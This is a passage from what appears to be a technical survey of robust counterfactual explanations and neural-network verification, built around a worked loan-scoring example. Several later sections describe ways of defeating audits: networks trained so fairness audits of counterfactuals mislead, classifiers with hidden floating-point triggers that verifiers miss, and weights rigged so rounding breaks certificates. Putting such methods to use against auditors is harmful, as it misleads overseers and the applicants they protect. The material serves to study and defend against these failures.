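On HELOC, almost four in five of the nearest counterfactuals became invalid after retraining. Making them robust at the smaller η roughly doubled their distance from the input on HELOC and increased it by about 40% on Give Me Some Credit. The larger η added more distance with no measurable benefit, since every counterfactual already stayed valid at the smaller one.

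The networks had two hidden layers of 6 to 20 neurons. The wrapped exact search took 13 to 19 seconds for 20 people on HELOC, while RNCE took 11 minutes at the larger η.

### PROPLACE and plausible targets

Robust targets can be unrealistic, because a search that optimises only for a high score may produce a combination of feature values that no real person has. *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation* (Jiang, Lan and colleagues, 2023) introduces PROPLACE, a method that finds the nearest training examples that pass the η test. It then searches only within the smallest convex shape that contains these examples and the applicant.

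Within that region, PROPLACE uses the same alternating search as Maragno and colleagues, but with a list of networks instead of a list of deviations. Each round adds the network within η that gives the current target the lowest score, until even that network produces the desired decision.

Suppose the nearest robust training examples for the loan applicant are (0.60, 0.30) and (0.70, 0.35), and η is 0.02. The region is a triangle with the applicant at one corner. With only the original network on the list, the nearest target is about (0.441, 0.382), but the worst network gives it an output of −0.066. With that network added, the target moves to about (0.473, 0.378) and the search ends. The total change is 0.195, slightly more than the 0.184 needed if only income were raised, because every other point in the triangle has less debt than the applicant.

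PROPLACE always finds a certified target if at least one training example passes the test. It finishes in a finite number of rounds, but the proven upper bound on that number grows exponentially with the number of features.

In the PROPLACE experiments, Jiang and colleagues explained 50 refusals per dataset and tested the results on 20 retrained networks. They measured plausibility with the local outlier factor, which is close to 1 for a typical point and above about 1.5 for an outlier. Both methods in this table kept all their counterfactuals valid:

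| Dataset | Exact search with test: distance / outlier factor | PROPLACE: distance / outlier factor |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.024 / 1.69 | 0.046 / 1.22 |
| COMPAS | 0.040 / 1.71 | 0.039 / 1.24 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.059 / 2.08 | 0.058 / 1.24 |
| HELOC | 0.044 / 2.48 | 0.057 / 1.04 |

On Adult, requiring plausibility almost doubled the distance. On COMPAS and Give Me Some Credit, it doesn't appear to have increased the distance, but an extra restriction can't bring the true nearest target closer, so the wrapped search had probably gone farther than necessary. The convex region is only a rough guide to plausibility, because a point halfway between two real applicants may describe nobody, for instance if one is a student and the other is retired.

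### Several separately trained networks

Sometimes the bank already has the other networks. It may have trained five with different random starting weights, found them equally accurate, and not yet chosen one. In *Counterfactual Explanations and Model Multiplicity*, Leofante, Botoeva and Rajani take an applicant whom every network refuses and look for one target that every network approves.

One method combines the networks into a single "product network", which runs copies of all the networks on the same input and uses a few extra neurons at the end to check whether every copy gives the desired decision. An ordinary verifier or mixed-integer solver can then search the product network for a counterfactual. Deciding whether one exists within a given distance is NP-complete, as it is for a single network.

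Suppose another loan network has weights of 1.5 and −0.5 in its first neuron and is otherwise identical. It refuses the original applicant, and also refuses (0.46, 0.40), with a score of −0.01. Both networks approve an income just above 0.467, so a counterfactual that is valid for both needs only a slightly higher income. A parameter range around the original network needs η = 0.5 to include the other one, and no applicant has a certified approval at that η. Checking a list of networks can therefore produce a valid counterfactual even when no counterfactual can be certified for a range that covers them.

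The problem is common in practice. Leofante and colleagues trained up to five networks on German credit data and generated 50 counterfactuals for each. With a search method by Van Looveren and Klaise, validity was 50% for two networks, 34% for three, 25.5% for four and 19.6% for five. These figures are close to one divided by the number of networks, which suggests that most counterfactuals worked only on the network they came from. The gradient method of Wachter and colleagues did better, at 67% to 98%.

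The product construction found a joint counterfactual for every applicant whom all the networks refused. Going from two networks to five barely changed the average distance on the credit data (0.35 to 0.36), but raised it from 0.37 to 0.57 on an air-pollution dataset. The pollution networks were only 52% accurate, so their disagreement isn't surprising. Even with 50 credit networks, the solver took only about 12 seconds per counterfactual. The guarantee covers only the networks on the list, so a network the bank trains next month may still refuse the applicant.

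### Sampling the parameter range

Exact checks over a parameter range become slow as networks grow. Marzari, Leofante and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistically Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, proved that this is unavoidable in the worst case unless P = NP. They showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether the range contains a network that does not assign the counterfactual to the target class. Like the hardness proof for ordinary verification, their proof encodes a satisfiability problem, but the adjustable weights represent the true-or-false variables and the input stays fixed.

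Their alternative, APΔS, draws random networks from the range and runs the target through each. If a fraction R of the networks in the range approve the target, the chance that n random ones all approve it is Rⁿ, which is about 0.001 for R = 0.995 and n = 1,378. So if all 1,378 approve, one can be 99.9% confident that at least 99.5% of the range does. APΔS starts with a small η, doubles it until some sampled network refuses the target, and then narrows down the limit by bisection. The 99.9% confidence applies to a single test, and a search that runs ten tests could wrongly accept a value of η in any of them.

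In the loan example, at (0.53, 0.40) with η = 0.05, the worst-case network outputs a refusal, but fewer than one in 100,000 random networks in the range do. Refusals are this rare because nearly all the relevant parameters have to move in the harmful direction together. Sampling with APΔS would therefore almost always accept this target, but the exact check rejects it.

That difference lets the sampling method find closer counterfactuals. On four datasets, they were 10% to 66% closer than those from the worst-case method. On three of the four, both methods kept all 50 counterfactuals valid on a retrained network. On the credit data, the sampling method kept 94% valid and the worst-case method kept 100%, so Marzari and colleagues' claim that they did not sacrifice robustness is slightly too strong.

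Sampling also requires few assumptions about the network's structure. It has been applied to TabNet, a transformer-like network for tabular data. The TabNet models had 31,000 to 41,000 parameters, and certifying each counterfactual took 5 to 11 seconds.

### Limiting how far predictions move

A small change in the parameters is neither necessary nor sufficient for the decisions to stay the same. Swapping the two neurons of the loan network, along with all their weights, moves some parameters by 2 and changes no decision. Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, therefore put no limit on how much the parameters change and make assumptions about the predictions instead. They call a change "naturally occurring" if the retrained networks' outputs average to the original output at every input, vary little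 on realistic inputs, and don't become too steep.

Their measure of robustness, Stability, samples k points xᵢ around the target, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. Write m for the original network's approval probability and γ for a limit on how steep any of the networks can be:

Stability = average of m(xᵢ) − γ·‖x′ − xᵢ‖

A target has high Stability if the network gives high approval scores throughout its neighbourhood. If we use the loan score in place of a probability, with σ = 0.02 and γ equal to the loan network's slope of 2.24, Stability is about 0.104 at (0.53, 0.40) and −0.036 at (0.46, 0.40), so only the farther target is above the threshold of zero.

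Hamman and colleagues prove that a retrained network's output at the target is at least Stability − t with probability at least

1 − exp(−k·t² / (8·(γₘ + γ)²·σ²))

where γₘ is the original network's steepness. The bound approaches certainty as k grows, which may look suspicious, since k only counts samples from the old network. The explanation is a further assumption in the theorem: for each retrained network, the average output around the target differs from the original average by less than t/2. Much of what the bank wants to know is therefore already in the assumptions.

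In practice γ is unknown, so they replace γ·‖x′ − xᵢ‖ with the observed difference |m(x′) − m(xᵢ)|. The theorem doesn't cover this version, but it performed well. They trained 50 new networks per dataset and compared the nearest counterfactuals with ones that their program had moved to more stable places. These are the results for new random starting weights:

| Dataset | Nearest: still valid | Distance | Stabilised: still valid | Distance |
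|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 39% | 0.40 | 98% | 1.02 |
| German credit | 59% | 1.42 | 98% | 4.81 |
| Cardiotocography | 75% | 0.21 | 100% | 1.11 |

They write that the method can improve robustness without significantly increasing the cost, but the distances here are 2.5 to 5 times as large.

Hamman and colleagues also prove that no counterfactual can stay valid for every similar network, because someone can invalidate a particular target by building a network that differs from the original only near that target. Marzari and colleagues add that a guarantee for naturally occurring changes doesn't carry over to a parameter range, because random networks from such a range often have a different average output. At small η the average difference was only about 0.01 to 0.03, so this problem is more theoretical for a target with a comfortable margin.

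*Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (Duell and Fan, 2026) uses networks that have a probability distribution over their parameters instead of a single value for each. An update lowers the approval probability by at most 2·√(D/2), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the update moves that distribution. In an example with breast-cancer data, adding 1% more data gave D = 0.00033. The probability was 0.998 both before and after the update, and the bound guaranteed at least 0.972. Starting from 0.998, approval is guaranteed until D reaches about 0.12. However, the example used a very low learning rate, which keeps updates small, and the bank only learns D after it has updated the network.

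### Does retraining stay within the range?

Marzari and colleagues measured this directly. They trained a network on half of each dataset, generated 50 counterfactuals with the worst-case method, retrained on all the data, and compared the parameters:

| Dataset | Certified η | Largest parameter change | Counterfactuals still valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.11 | 0.27 | 100% |
| NO2 (air pollution) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 100% |
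| SBA (small-business loans) | 0.11 | 0.25 | 100% |
| Credit | 0.05 | 1.28 | 100% |

Retraining always changed the network 2 to 26 times as much as the certificates allowed, so none of them applied to the new network, yet every counterfactual remained valid. Marzari and colleagues conclude that worst-case guarantees may be stricter than necessary. One can also conclude that the certificates did not explain this result. The counterfactuals probably remained valid because of the extra margin that the targets needed to pass the test. With only one retrained network per dataset, the experiment gives little evidence of how often counterfactuals remain valid outside the certified range.

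Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, ran a much larger test. They trained five networks on each of four datasets and made 200 altered versions of each, 25 for each of eight kinds of change. The changes included new random starting weights, resampled or additional training data, a different architecture, and random parameter changes within fixed limits. They generated all counterfactuals without access to the altered networks.

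The certificates cover the random parameter changes, which altered only 0.95% of decisions on test data. New starting weights altered 4.6%, a new architecture 4.7%, and resampled training data 4.9%.

This affected APΔS most. On breast-cancer data, 94% of its counterfactuals survived random parameter changes, but only 11% survived new starting weights. Averaged over all eight kinds of change, 58% survived on that dataset and 84% to 96% on the others. Its η came from brief fine-tuning runs, so the method protected against much smaller changes than full retraining. A separate final test of its probabilistic certificates confirmed 78% to 99% of the requested counterfactuals, depending on the dataset.

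RNCE did far better. Between 98% and 99% of its counterfactuals survived retraining and changes of architecture, even though its certificate covers neither. It returns real training examples, which tend to lie deeper inside the approved region, while APΔS produced the targets closest to the applicants of any method. Distance doesn't fully explain the difference, because the nearest approved training examples were about as far from the applicants as the robust methods' counterfactuals, but survived 12 to 18 percentage points less often on three datasets. Examples that pass the parameter test therefore seem to be safer even when the new network is outside the test's range. Kostrzewa and Zięba warn that another way of retraining could still invalidate many of them.

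The most reliable method, RobX, has no certificate against parameter changes. It moves the counterfactual towards a training example around which the network predicts the desired outcome with high confidence that varies little. More than 99% of its counterfactuals stayed valid under every kind of change tested. Its stricter setting produced the most distant counterfactuals on every dataset. On HELOC, that setting increased the distance by 43% over the milder one without making the counterfactuals noticeably more robust.

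### Guarantees that match the retraining

A worst-case certificate doesn't cover a new network that falls outside the range. Even inside the range, an APΔS certificate may show that 99.5% of networks classify the target as approved, but the applicant doesn't necessarily have a 99.5% chance of approval after retraining, because training doesn't choose parameters at random.

Sampling from the process that will produce the next network makes more sense. BetaRCE, another method in the comparison by Kostrzewa and Zięba, trains a collection of networks in the ways the user considers likely, and calculates a lower bound on the chance that such a network approves the target. In every test, more than 91% of its counterfactuals stayed valid, and on three of the four datasets they required smaller changes than those from RNCE or RobX. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual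 Explanations* (2026) also uses a collection of networks, and lets the user set the minimum average approval probability without retraining the explanation method. Such methods can still fail if the bank retrains in a way that the collection did not cover.

A bank that wants a worst-case guarantee can instead enforce the assumption by restricting fine-tuning so that no parameter moves more than η from its value when the bank gave the advice. The limit must be measured from those original values, because two updates of η each can move a parameter by 2η. This restriction rules out a new architecture and may prevent the network from learning what the new data show.

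The bank could also account for its earlier promises when it trains the new network. Jiang and colleagues describe work by Ferrario and Loi, who add earlier counterfactuals to the training data so that they are more likely to stay valid under the new network, and by Guo and colleagues, who train a network for accuracy and robust counterfactuals together. As of 2024, Jiang and colleagues knew of no other approach with a guarantee for every network in a parameter range. They suggest building their interval test into training, so that an ordinary gradient search would find robust counterfactuals. Until that is possible, the bank can run every promised target through the new network before putting it into use. This takes one calculation per applicant and shows exactly which promises the update would break.

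## What an auditor can and cannot conclude from a certificate

The bank may offer its certificates as evidence when an auditor examines its lending. Each certificate covers one network and one region of inputs, but the auditor usually wants to know something broader, such as whether the bank keeps its promises or treats applicants fairly. How far a certificate supports such a conclusion depends on details that the term "formally verified" doesn't specify.

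### What a certificate has to state

Take the certificate that the loan network approves everyone within 0.05 of (0.53, 0.40), and suppose that an income of 1 on the network's scale means £100,000. An auditor needs six details to read it:

| Detail | In this certificate | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Network | the current weights and biases | If the score's constant has since moved from −0.50 to −0.53, the network refuses an applicant at the corner (0.48, 0.45). |
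| Preprocessing | income divided by £100,000 | If the bank now divides by £120,000, an income of £53,000 becomes 0.44, and the network refuses it at a debt of 0.40. |
| Region | each feature within 0.05 | "Within 0.07" is also true if it means straight-line distance, but the network refuses someone who misses both targets by 0.07. |
| Property | approval, s > 0 | Ruling out one rival class, as ViTaX does, still lets a third class win. |
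| Verifier | name, version, settings and number format | A bug that someone finds later may affect the result. |
| Answer | "proved" | A sampled probability or a timeout proves nothing about the worst case. |

The choice of distance measure matters more as the number of features grows. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) certifies images of handwritten digits up to a straight-line distance of 0.3. If all 784 pixels change by the same amount, each can change by at most 0.0107.

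A finished explanation can also fail to show that some queries timed out, which is why De Palma and colleagues list unknown features separately. An auditor should ask for the answer to each query as well as the final explanation.

### Regions too small to matter

To judge a certified radius, an auditor has to compare it with the deviations that occur in practice. An income target of 0.451, for example, has a certified radius of 0.0007, or £70 on this scale. A bank could truthfully call that target "certified robust", although few applicants could hit it to within £70. One benchmark in the 2026 verification contest, described by Ladner and colleagues, involves a robot's camera that moves while viewing an object. The certified movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. The benchmark is a reasonable test of verifiers, but "robust to camera movement"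 would be a misleading summary of a proof that covers such small movements.

### Choosing among valid explanations

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender who tells a rejected woman that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. The lender does not mention that she would also have got it if she were a man. Both counterfactuals are valid, and a verifier could certify a box around the first without revealing that the second exists.

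An explanation is called cherry-picked if it is not the best one by the provider's own criterion. The lender in the example claimed to prefer explanations that change few features, so it should have given the one about gender. But a provider can choose the criterion after seeing the candidates. In another example, an applicant has five valid counterfactuals. The one with the fewest changes raises income by €3,000 and switches gender. If the provider instead claims to minimise distance on scaled features, the best one keeps gender the same and changes income, age and type of employment. Its distance is 1.025, compared with 1.044 for the first, so a different scaling could reverse the order.

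Hinns and colleagues studied whether an auditor can detect such cherry-picking with full, partial or no access to the procedure that generated the explanations. They found detection extremely limited even with full access, because ordinary variation between valid counterfactuals was often larger than the effect of cherry-picking. They recommend standard, reproducible procedures over attempts to detect manipulation afterwards. In one example, *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) shows that a provider could bring every feature of a rejected credit applicant into the explanation by switching between explanation algorithms. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) attributes this freedom to the lack of any uniquely correct explanation.

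A verifier helps if the auditor chooses the query. The auditor can check whether gender alone decided a case by switching gender and fixing every other feature, which takes one run of the network. To check whether gender matters in combination with small changes to income and debt, the auditor can let those features vary too and use the verifier to search for a counterexample that appears only when gender changes. Neither query depends on how the bank ranks its explanations. If the bank committed to a distance measure in advance, the auditor can also request a proof that no closer counterfactual exists, which is the lower bound that MACE produces.

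### Models trained to pass an audit

Besides cherry-picking explanations, a dishonest bank could train its network to produce favourable ones. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained networks to mislead an audit that compares two groups by their average distance to a counterfactual. The distances looked similar, but shifting the favoured group's data slightly before the search, for example by adding half a year to a man's age, led to a much closer counterfactual.

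The trick works against searches that follow a gradient and stop at the first local optimum. Training shapes the network so that a search from the real data ends at a distant approved input, while a search from the shifted data ends at a nearby one. On data about crime in US communities, the search of Wachter and colleagues found counterfactuals at an average distance of 35.7 for the protected group and 35.3 for the others. After the shift, the distance for the others fell to 1.8. Across four search methods and two datasets, the shift made counterfactuals 1.8 to 20 times closer, and the manipulated networks were nearly as accurate as ordinary ones.

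Slack and colleagues did not test certificates, but their results suggest that a certified distance would expose the manipulation. If a counterfactual lies 1.8 away, no sound verifier can prove that there is none within 30. A certified box around the distant target would not help, because the network really does give everyone in the box the better decision. The networks had four layers of 200 neurons, so an exact search for the nearest counterfactual might not finish, but finding any counterfactual closer than 30 would be enough to expose the manipulation. Even without a verifier, adding random noise to the starting point reduced the favoured group's advantage from 20-fold to 1.2-fold on the crime data, though the network trained against this defence was also less accurate.

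### The verified network and the running one

Most verifiers analyze a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a fixed number of digits. In single precision, a common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding. In 64-bit double precision, it gives 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both formats. Parallel hardware may add numbers in an order that depends on the software, the processor and the number of inputs processed at once.

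Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used such sums as triggers for hidden behaviour. They took a digit classifier with an accuracy of 98.11% and added neurons that detect the number format or the order of addition. When a trigger fires, the network changes its predictions and accuracy drops to 0.11%. They ran the order-sensitive networks in eight environments and tested all the networks with ten verifier set-ups, including several versions of β-CROWN:

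| What triggers the hidden behaviour | Environments in which it fired | Verifier set-ups that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | whenever the network ran in the targeted format | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

In one environment, the network in the second row misclassified nearly every image when it processed them one at a time, but worked normally when it processed ten at once. An auditor who tested it only in batches of ten would have missed these errors.

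Szász and colleagues also prove that the problem extends beyond particular programs. Interval bounds contain the running network's output if the verifier uses the same number format, rounding and order of addition as the deployed system. If the order is unknown or varies, the real output can fall outside the bounds. Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes in the third row to luck. The lesson for an auditor is to ask for a deterministic environment and a verifier that matches its arithmetic exactly.

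These networks were built to deceive, and Murray's experiments suggest that rounding is much less of a problem in ordinary ones. Murray tested certificates from a formally verified program that calculates exactly. For three ordinary image classifiers, a search found false certificates only for changes between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the radii researchers normally use, a search among valid 8-bit images found none.

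Someone who controls the weights can make the rounding errors much larger. In the loan network, they could change the first neuron's bias from 0 to 1,000,000 and the constant in the score from −0.5 to −1,000,000.5. In exact arithmetic, every decision stays the same, so the certificate for the box around (0.53, 0.40) still holds. But single-precision numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart. At the corner (0.48, 0.45), the first neuron should output 1,000,000.51, but the computer stores 1,000,000.5. The score is then 0 instead of 0.01, so the network refuses an applicant whose approval the bank has certified.

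Murray did the same to the digit classifier. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found an image within the certified distance that the running network classified differently. On a similarly altered classifier for CIFAR-10 photographs, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

The remedy is to calculate how far rounding can move the output anywhere in the region, and to issue a certificate only if the margin is larger. Murray's new program does this in under 17 milliseconds per input for fully connected networks, and it issues no certificates for the rigged networks. With the correction, the share of test images that were both classified correctly and certified fell from 95.40% to 95.31% for digits, and from 35.95% to 27.52% for CIFAR-10. In double precision, the share did not fall. According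 to Murray, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NNV all assume exact arithmetic. ViTaX and FaVeX build on tools from this group, so their certificates do not include such a correction.

For the original loan network, single-precision errors are below one millionth, so a certificate for s > 0.001 instead of s > 0 would easily allow for them. That margin would be far too small for the rigged version, so the auditor needs a bound on the rounding error of the actual network. The contest organisers faced a similar problem when judging counterexamples. They now accept a counterexample that misses the output condition by up to 0.0001 without penalising the tool, but they do not let it overturn another tool's proof. They concede that for inputs this close to the boundary, the verdict can depend on the software that runs the network.

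### Bugs in verifiers

A bug in the verifier can also make it wrong about the exact network. Such errors are hard to notice because a false "proved" looks the same as a correct one until someone finds a counterexample. Proofs matter most for queries where no counterexample is known.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench*, a set of queries with known counterexamples. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs and to withstand attacks everywhere else. They kept only the 206 planted counterexamples that strong searches failed to find. Any verifier that reports "proved" on one of these queries is wrong.

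α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou all did so. The first two shared a bug in auto_LiRPA, a software library that both use to compute bounds. For layers that average neighbouring values, the library assumed that the averaging windows never overlap, and it silently returned wrong bounds when they did. An auditor who ran both verifiers and saw them agree would have gained false confidence. The developers have since fixed the bug. Marabou wrongly "proved" 19 of 20 queries about vision transformers, and its developers suspected a problem with an external solver but did not find the exact cause. No verifier made a false claim about the fully connected ReLU networks, which are the type that a credit scorer would most likely use.

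The 2026 contest gives a rough idea of how common errors are now. The organisers counted 94 results from NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN as incorrect or missing a valid counterexample, and none from Vibecheck, PyRAT or NNV. A count of zero is encouraging, but the tool may still have bugs, since the organisers can usually recognise a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.

### Proofs that another program can check

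Verifiers are large programs optimised for speed, so proving them correct is impractical. Instead, a verifier can output a proof that a much simpler program can check. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced this for Marabou. The proof is a tree that records every case split. Each branch ends with a list of weights that, by Farkas' lemma, combine the remaining inequalities into a contradiction.

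For the box around (0.53, 0.40), the tree has one split, with the same two cases as the branch-and-bound proof. Suppose that the network refused someone in the box, so that s ≤ 0. The weights lead to a contradiction in both cases:

| Case | Score | Weights for "income ≥ 0.48" and "debt ≤ 0.45" | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| second neuron off | 2·income − debt − 0.5 | 2 and 1 | s ≥ 0.96 − 0.45 − 0.5 = 0.01 |
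| second neuron on | income − 2·debt + 0.5 | 1 and 2 | s ≥ 0.48 − 0.90 + 0.5 = 0.08 |

A checker confirms that the tree matches the query and that the two cases cover everything, then multiplies and adds. The check does not depend on how the verifier found the weights. If a branch fails the check, the claim may still be true, since a verifier can write a faulty proof of a true statement. Another solver can then try to prove that branch.

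The drawback of these proofs is their size. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a proof grows with the number of case splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes unnecessary steps, which shortened proofs by 37% to 82% but made verification 7% to 20% slower.

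The checker then becomes the program the auditor has to trust. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that the checker should meet a higher standard than the verifier and ideally have a proof of its own soundness. Marabou's first checker was part of Marabou. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a replacement whose developers proved its core correct.

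Other researchers verify parts of the verifier directly. *TorchLean* (2026) provides interval bounds with a machine-checked proof of soundness, but a full version of α,β-CROWN in the same system was still in progress. In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) verified the component of the tool VeRAPAk that divides up the input region, but not the interchangeable routines that examine each part. The contest organisers hope eventually to require a checkable proof with every "proved" answer, but for now most such answers depend on trusting the verifier.

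Even a checked proof about a network in exact arithmetic may not hold when the network runs in floating-point arithmetic. The program that Murray refuted had been formally verified, and its conclusions were correct for the network in exact arithmetic.

### From single cases to the whole model

Even a large collection of correct certificates can cover very little of a model's input space. In the loan network, a box with δ = 0.05 covers 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of all possible inputs. With ten features, a box of the same width covers 0.1¹⁰, or one ten-billionth, so a million non-overlapping boxes would cover only 0.01%.

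Real applicants are not spread evenly over the possible inputs, so these figures exaggerate the problem somewhat. An auditor can instead draw a random sample of actual applicants and try to certify each case. If all 300 people in a sample have certificates, the auditor can be 95% confident that at least 99% of the population would get one. Each certificate is a proof, but the conclusion about the population is statistical, and it holds only for the population that the auditor sampled.

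The bank also could not certify everyone, because inputs near the decision boundary have no certificate at the chosen radius. In the loan network, about 15% of all possible inputs are too close to the boundary for δ = 0.05. A small disadvantage is most likely to change the outcome in these cases.

Correct certificates can hide discrimination if the bank chooses which cases to show the auditor. Suppose the network also took as input which of two groups an applicant belonged to, and subtracted 0.10 from the score of everyone in group B. At (0.46, 0.40) it would approve a member of group A with a score of 0.02 and refuse a member of group B with −0.08. But group membership would change the decision for only 4.8% of possible combinations of income and debt. For the rest, the bank could truthfully certify that the applicant's group made no difference, and it could choose 100 cases for the auditor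 entirely from these. If the auditor instead drew 100 combinations at random, the chance of drawing none of the affected ones would be 0.7%.

A global query would answer this without sampling. It would run two copies of the network on applicants who differ only in their group, let income and debt take any value, and search for a pair with different decisions. Ladner and colleagues report that the contest's query language could not express properties of several copies of a network until a new version came out in 2026. Verifiers already handle some properties over an entire input space, as in one of the contest's benchmarks for control systems with two to six inputs. Networks with many features will be harder to verify because the query must cover the whole input space.

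Even a proof that group membership never affects a decision would not show that the groups have equal approval rates. If members of group B have lower incomes on average, the network will refuse a larger share of them. Approval rates depend on who applies, and a query about the network contains no information about the applicants.

### Checking without access to the weights

Banks often keep their models secret, so an auditor may only be able to submit inputs and see decisions. The auditor can refute a certificate by finding one refused input inside a supposedly approved region, but cannot confirm a certificate this way. The bank could also use one network for decisions and another for explanations, or change the network after the audit.

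*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with two cryptographic tools. The first is a commitment, a short string that the bank computes from its weights and publishes. It does not reveal the weights, but it prevents the bank from later claiming to have used different ones. The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a customer that the bank did a stated calculation correctly with the committed weights, without revealing anything else about them.

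ExpProof uses these tools for LIME, which samples points around an input and fits a simple linear model to the network's decisions. The bank and the customer each contribute a random number to the sampling, so neither can pick favourable points. In tests on credit and census data, the networks had two layers of 16 neurons and 14 to 23 input features. The bank needed at most about a minute and a half to create a proof on a server with 64 processors. The customer could check the 13-kilobyte proof in 0.12 seconds. A variant that first searches for a nearby point with the opposite decision needed almost five minutes.

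The proof shows that the bank ran LIME correctly on the committed network. It doesn't show that LIME's explanation is accurate, or that any property holds for every input in a region. Yadav and colleagues point out that the bank could commit to a network it had trained to give innocent-looking explanations for biased decisions. Ruling that out would take a further proof about how the bank trained the network.

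In principle, a bank could use the same approach for a verifier's certificate, proving in zero knowledge that it holds weights matching the commitment and a proof tree that passes the checker. For the loan network, the proof would hide the weights and confirm a handful of multiplications and comparisons. Yadav and colleagues mention a related possibility, a zero-knowledge proof of the radius within which a network's decision stays the same, and cite a 2024 method for neural networks. The computation would grow with the size of the proof tree, so a certificate that needed millions of case splits could require too much computation to check this way.

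Zero-knowledge systems work with whole numbers, so Yadav and colleagues rounded the weights to four decimal places, which lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The guarantee then applies to the rounded network, so the bank has to use that network for its decisions too. *TAO* (2025) describes a protocol that checks computations in ordinary floating-point arithmetic and accepts results within calculated error limits. If two parties disagree, the protocol narrows the dispute to a single operation that takes little computation to check. This could help establish that the bank ran the network it committed to, but the auditor would still need a certificate whose margin is larger than the errors the protocol tolerates.

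## What a certified explanation tells the person affected

Few people who are refused a loan will check the proof behind the explanation. They receive a sentence such as "if your income rose to £53,000, we would approve the loan", and have to decide whether to act on it, dispute the decision or give up.

### Three claims in one sentence

The certificate for a counterfactual explanation proves only that the network would decide differently if the applicant made the stated change. An applicant could reasonably also take the explanation to mean that they can make the change and that it would leave them better off.

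Whether this applicant can raise their income from £30,000 to £53,000 depends on their skills, their health and the local employers, none of which are inputs to the network. Leofante and Lomuscio write that the changes in their explanations are "achievable in practice", but the proof does not show this. The proof relies on a list of changeable features that someone drew up in advance. If education is on the list, it counts as changeable both for a student in their final year and for a parent with two jobs.

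Even an achievable change may improve the decision without improving the applicant's ability to repay. The network receives the same inputs for an applicant who reaches £53,000 through a permanent promotion as for one who reaches it through a year of overtime, but the overtime may end before the loan is repaid.

In medicine, the difference between a network's estimate and a patient's actual risk can be dangerous. Kenny and Huang (2023), in *The Utility of "Even if..." Semifactual Explanation to Optimise Positive Outcomes*, suggest telling patients that they could halve the dose of a drug and still be at low risk of a disease. A verifier could prove that the network's risk estimate stays low at half the dose, but the patient's actual risk depends on what the drug does. If the network was trained on data in which doctors gave lower doses to patients with milder cases, its estimate could be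 badly wrong.

### People who cannot exist

Suppose a debt of 1 on the network's scale means £50,000, so the applicant owes £20,000. The certificate around (0.53, 0.40) then covers incomes from £48,000 to £58,000 and debts from £17,500 to £22,500.

Suppose the network also took the ratio of debt to income as an input. At the target the ratio is 0.377, and a box with δ = 0.05 lets it range from 0.327 to 0.427, whatever the income and debt are. The box therefore contains an applicant who cannot exist, with an income of £58,000, a debt of £17,500 and a ratio of 0.42. Those amounts give a ratio of 0.30. The box also leaves out a possible applicant who earns £48,000 and owes £22,500, because their ratio is 0.47.

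Impossible applicants inside the box can make the certified radius smaller than necessary, because the verifier may return one of them as a counterexample, but they do not make the certificate false. Real applicants outside the box are a bigger problem, because someone could stay within the stated limits on income and debt and still have no guarantee. The bank can avoid both problems by having the query compute the ratio from income and debt, provided that the verifier can handle division.

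### When one change causes another

Other links between features are causal. For example, an applicant who takes a better-paid job an hour's drive away may need to borrow money for a car. A certificate that assumes a debt of about £20,000 does not apply once the debt has grown.

Causal recourse is an attempt to predict such side effects before giving advice. It uses a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that give each feature as a function of its direct causes, plus a remainder for everything else about the person. For example, the model might contain the equation

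debt = 0.4·income + remainder

The applicant's own data, 0.40 = 0.12 + remainder, give a remainder of 0.28. The program keeps this number, sets income to its new value and recalculates the debt. At an income of 0.53 the debt becomes 0.492, or £24,600. The right advice depends heavily on the equation:

| Change in debt per £10,000 of extra income | Debt at an income of £53,000 | Score | Income needed for approval |
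|---|---|---|---|
| £2,500 less (the applicant pays some off) | £14,250 | 0.275 | above £42,000 |
| none | £20,000 | 0.16 | above £45,000 |
| £2,000 more | £24,600 | 0.046 | above £48,750 |
| £3,000 more | £26,900 | −0.046 | no income is enough |

In the third row, the network still approves the applicant at £53,000, but the certificate doesn't cover this case because the debt is above £22,500. In the last row, an applicant who followed the advice exactly would get another refusal.

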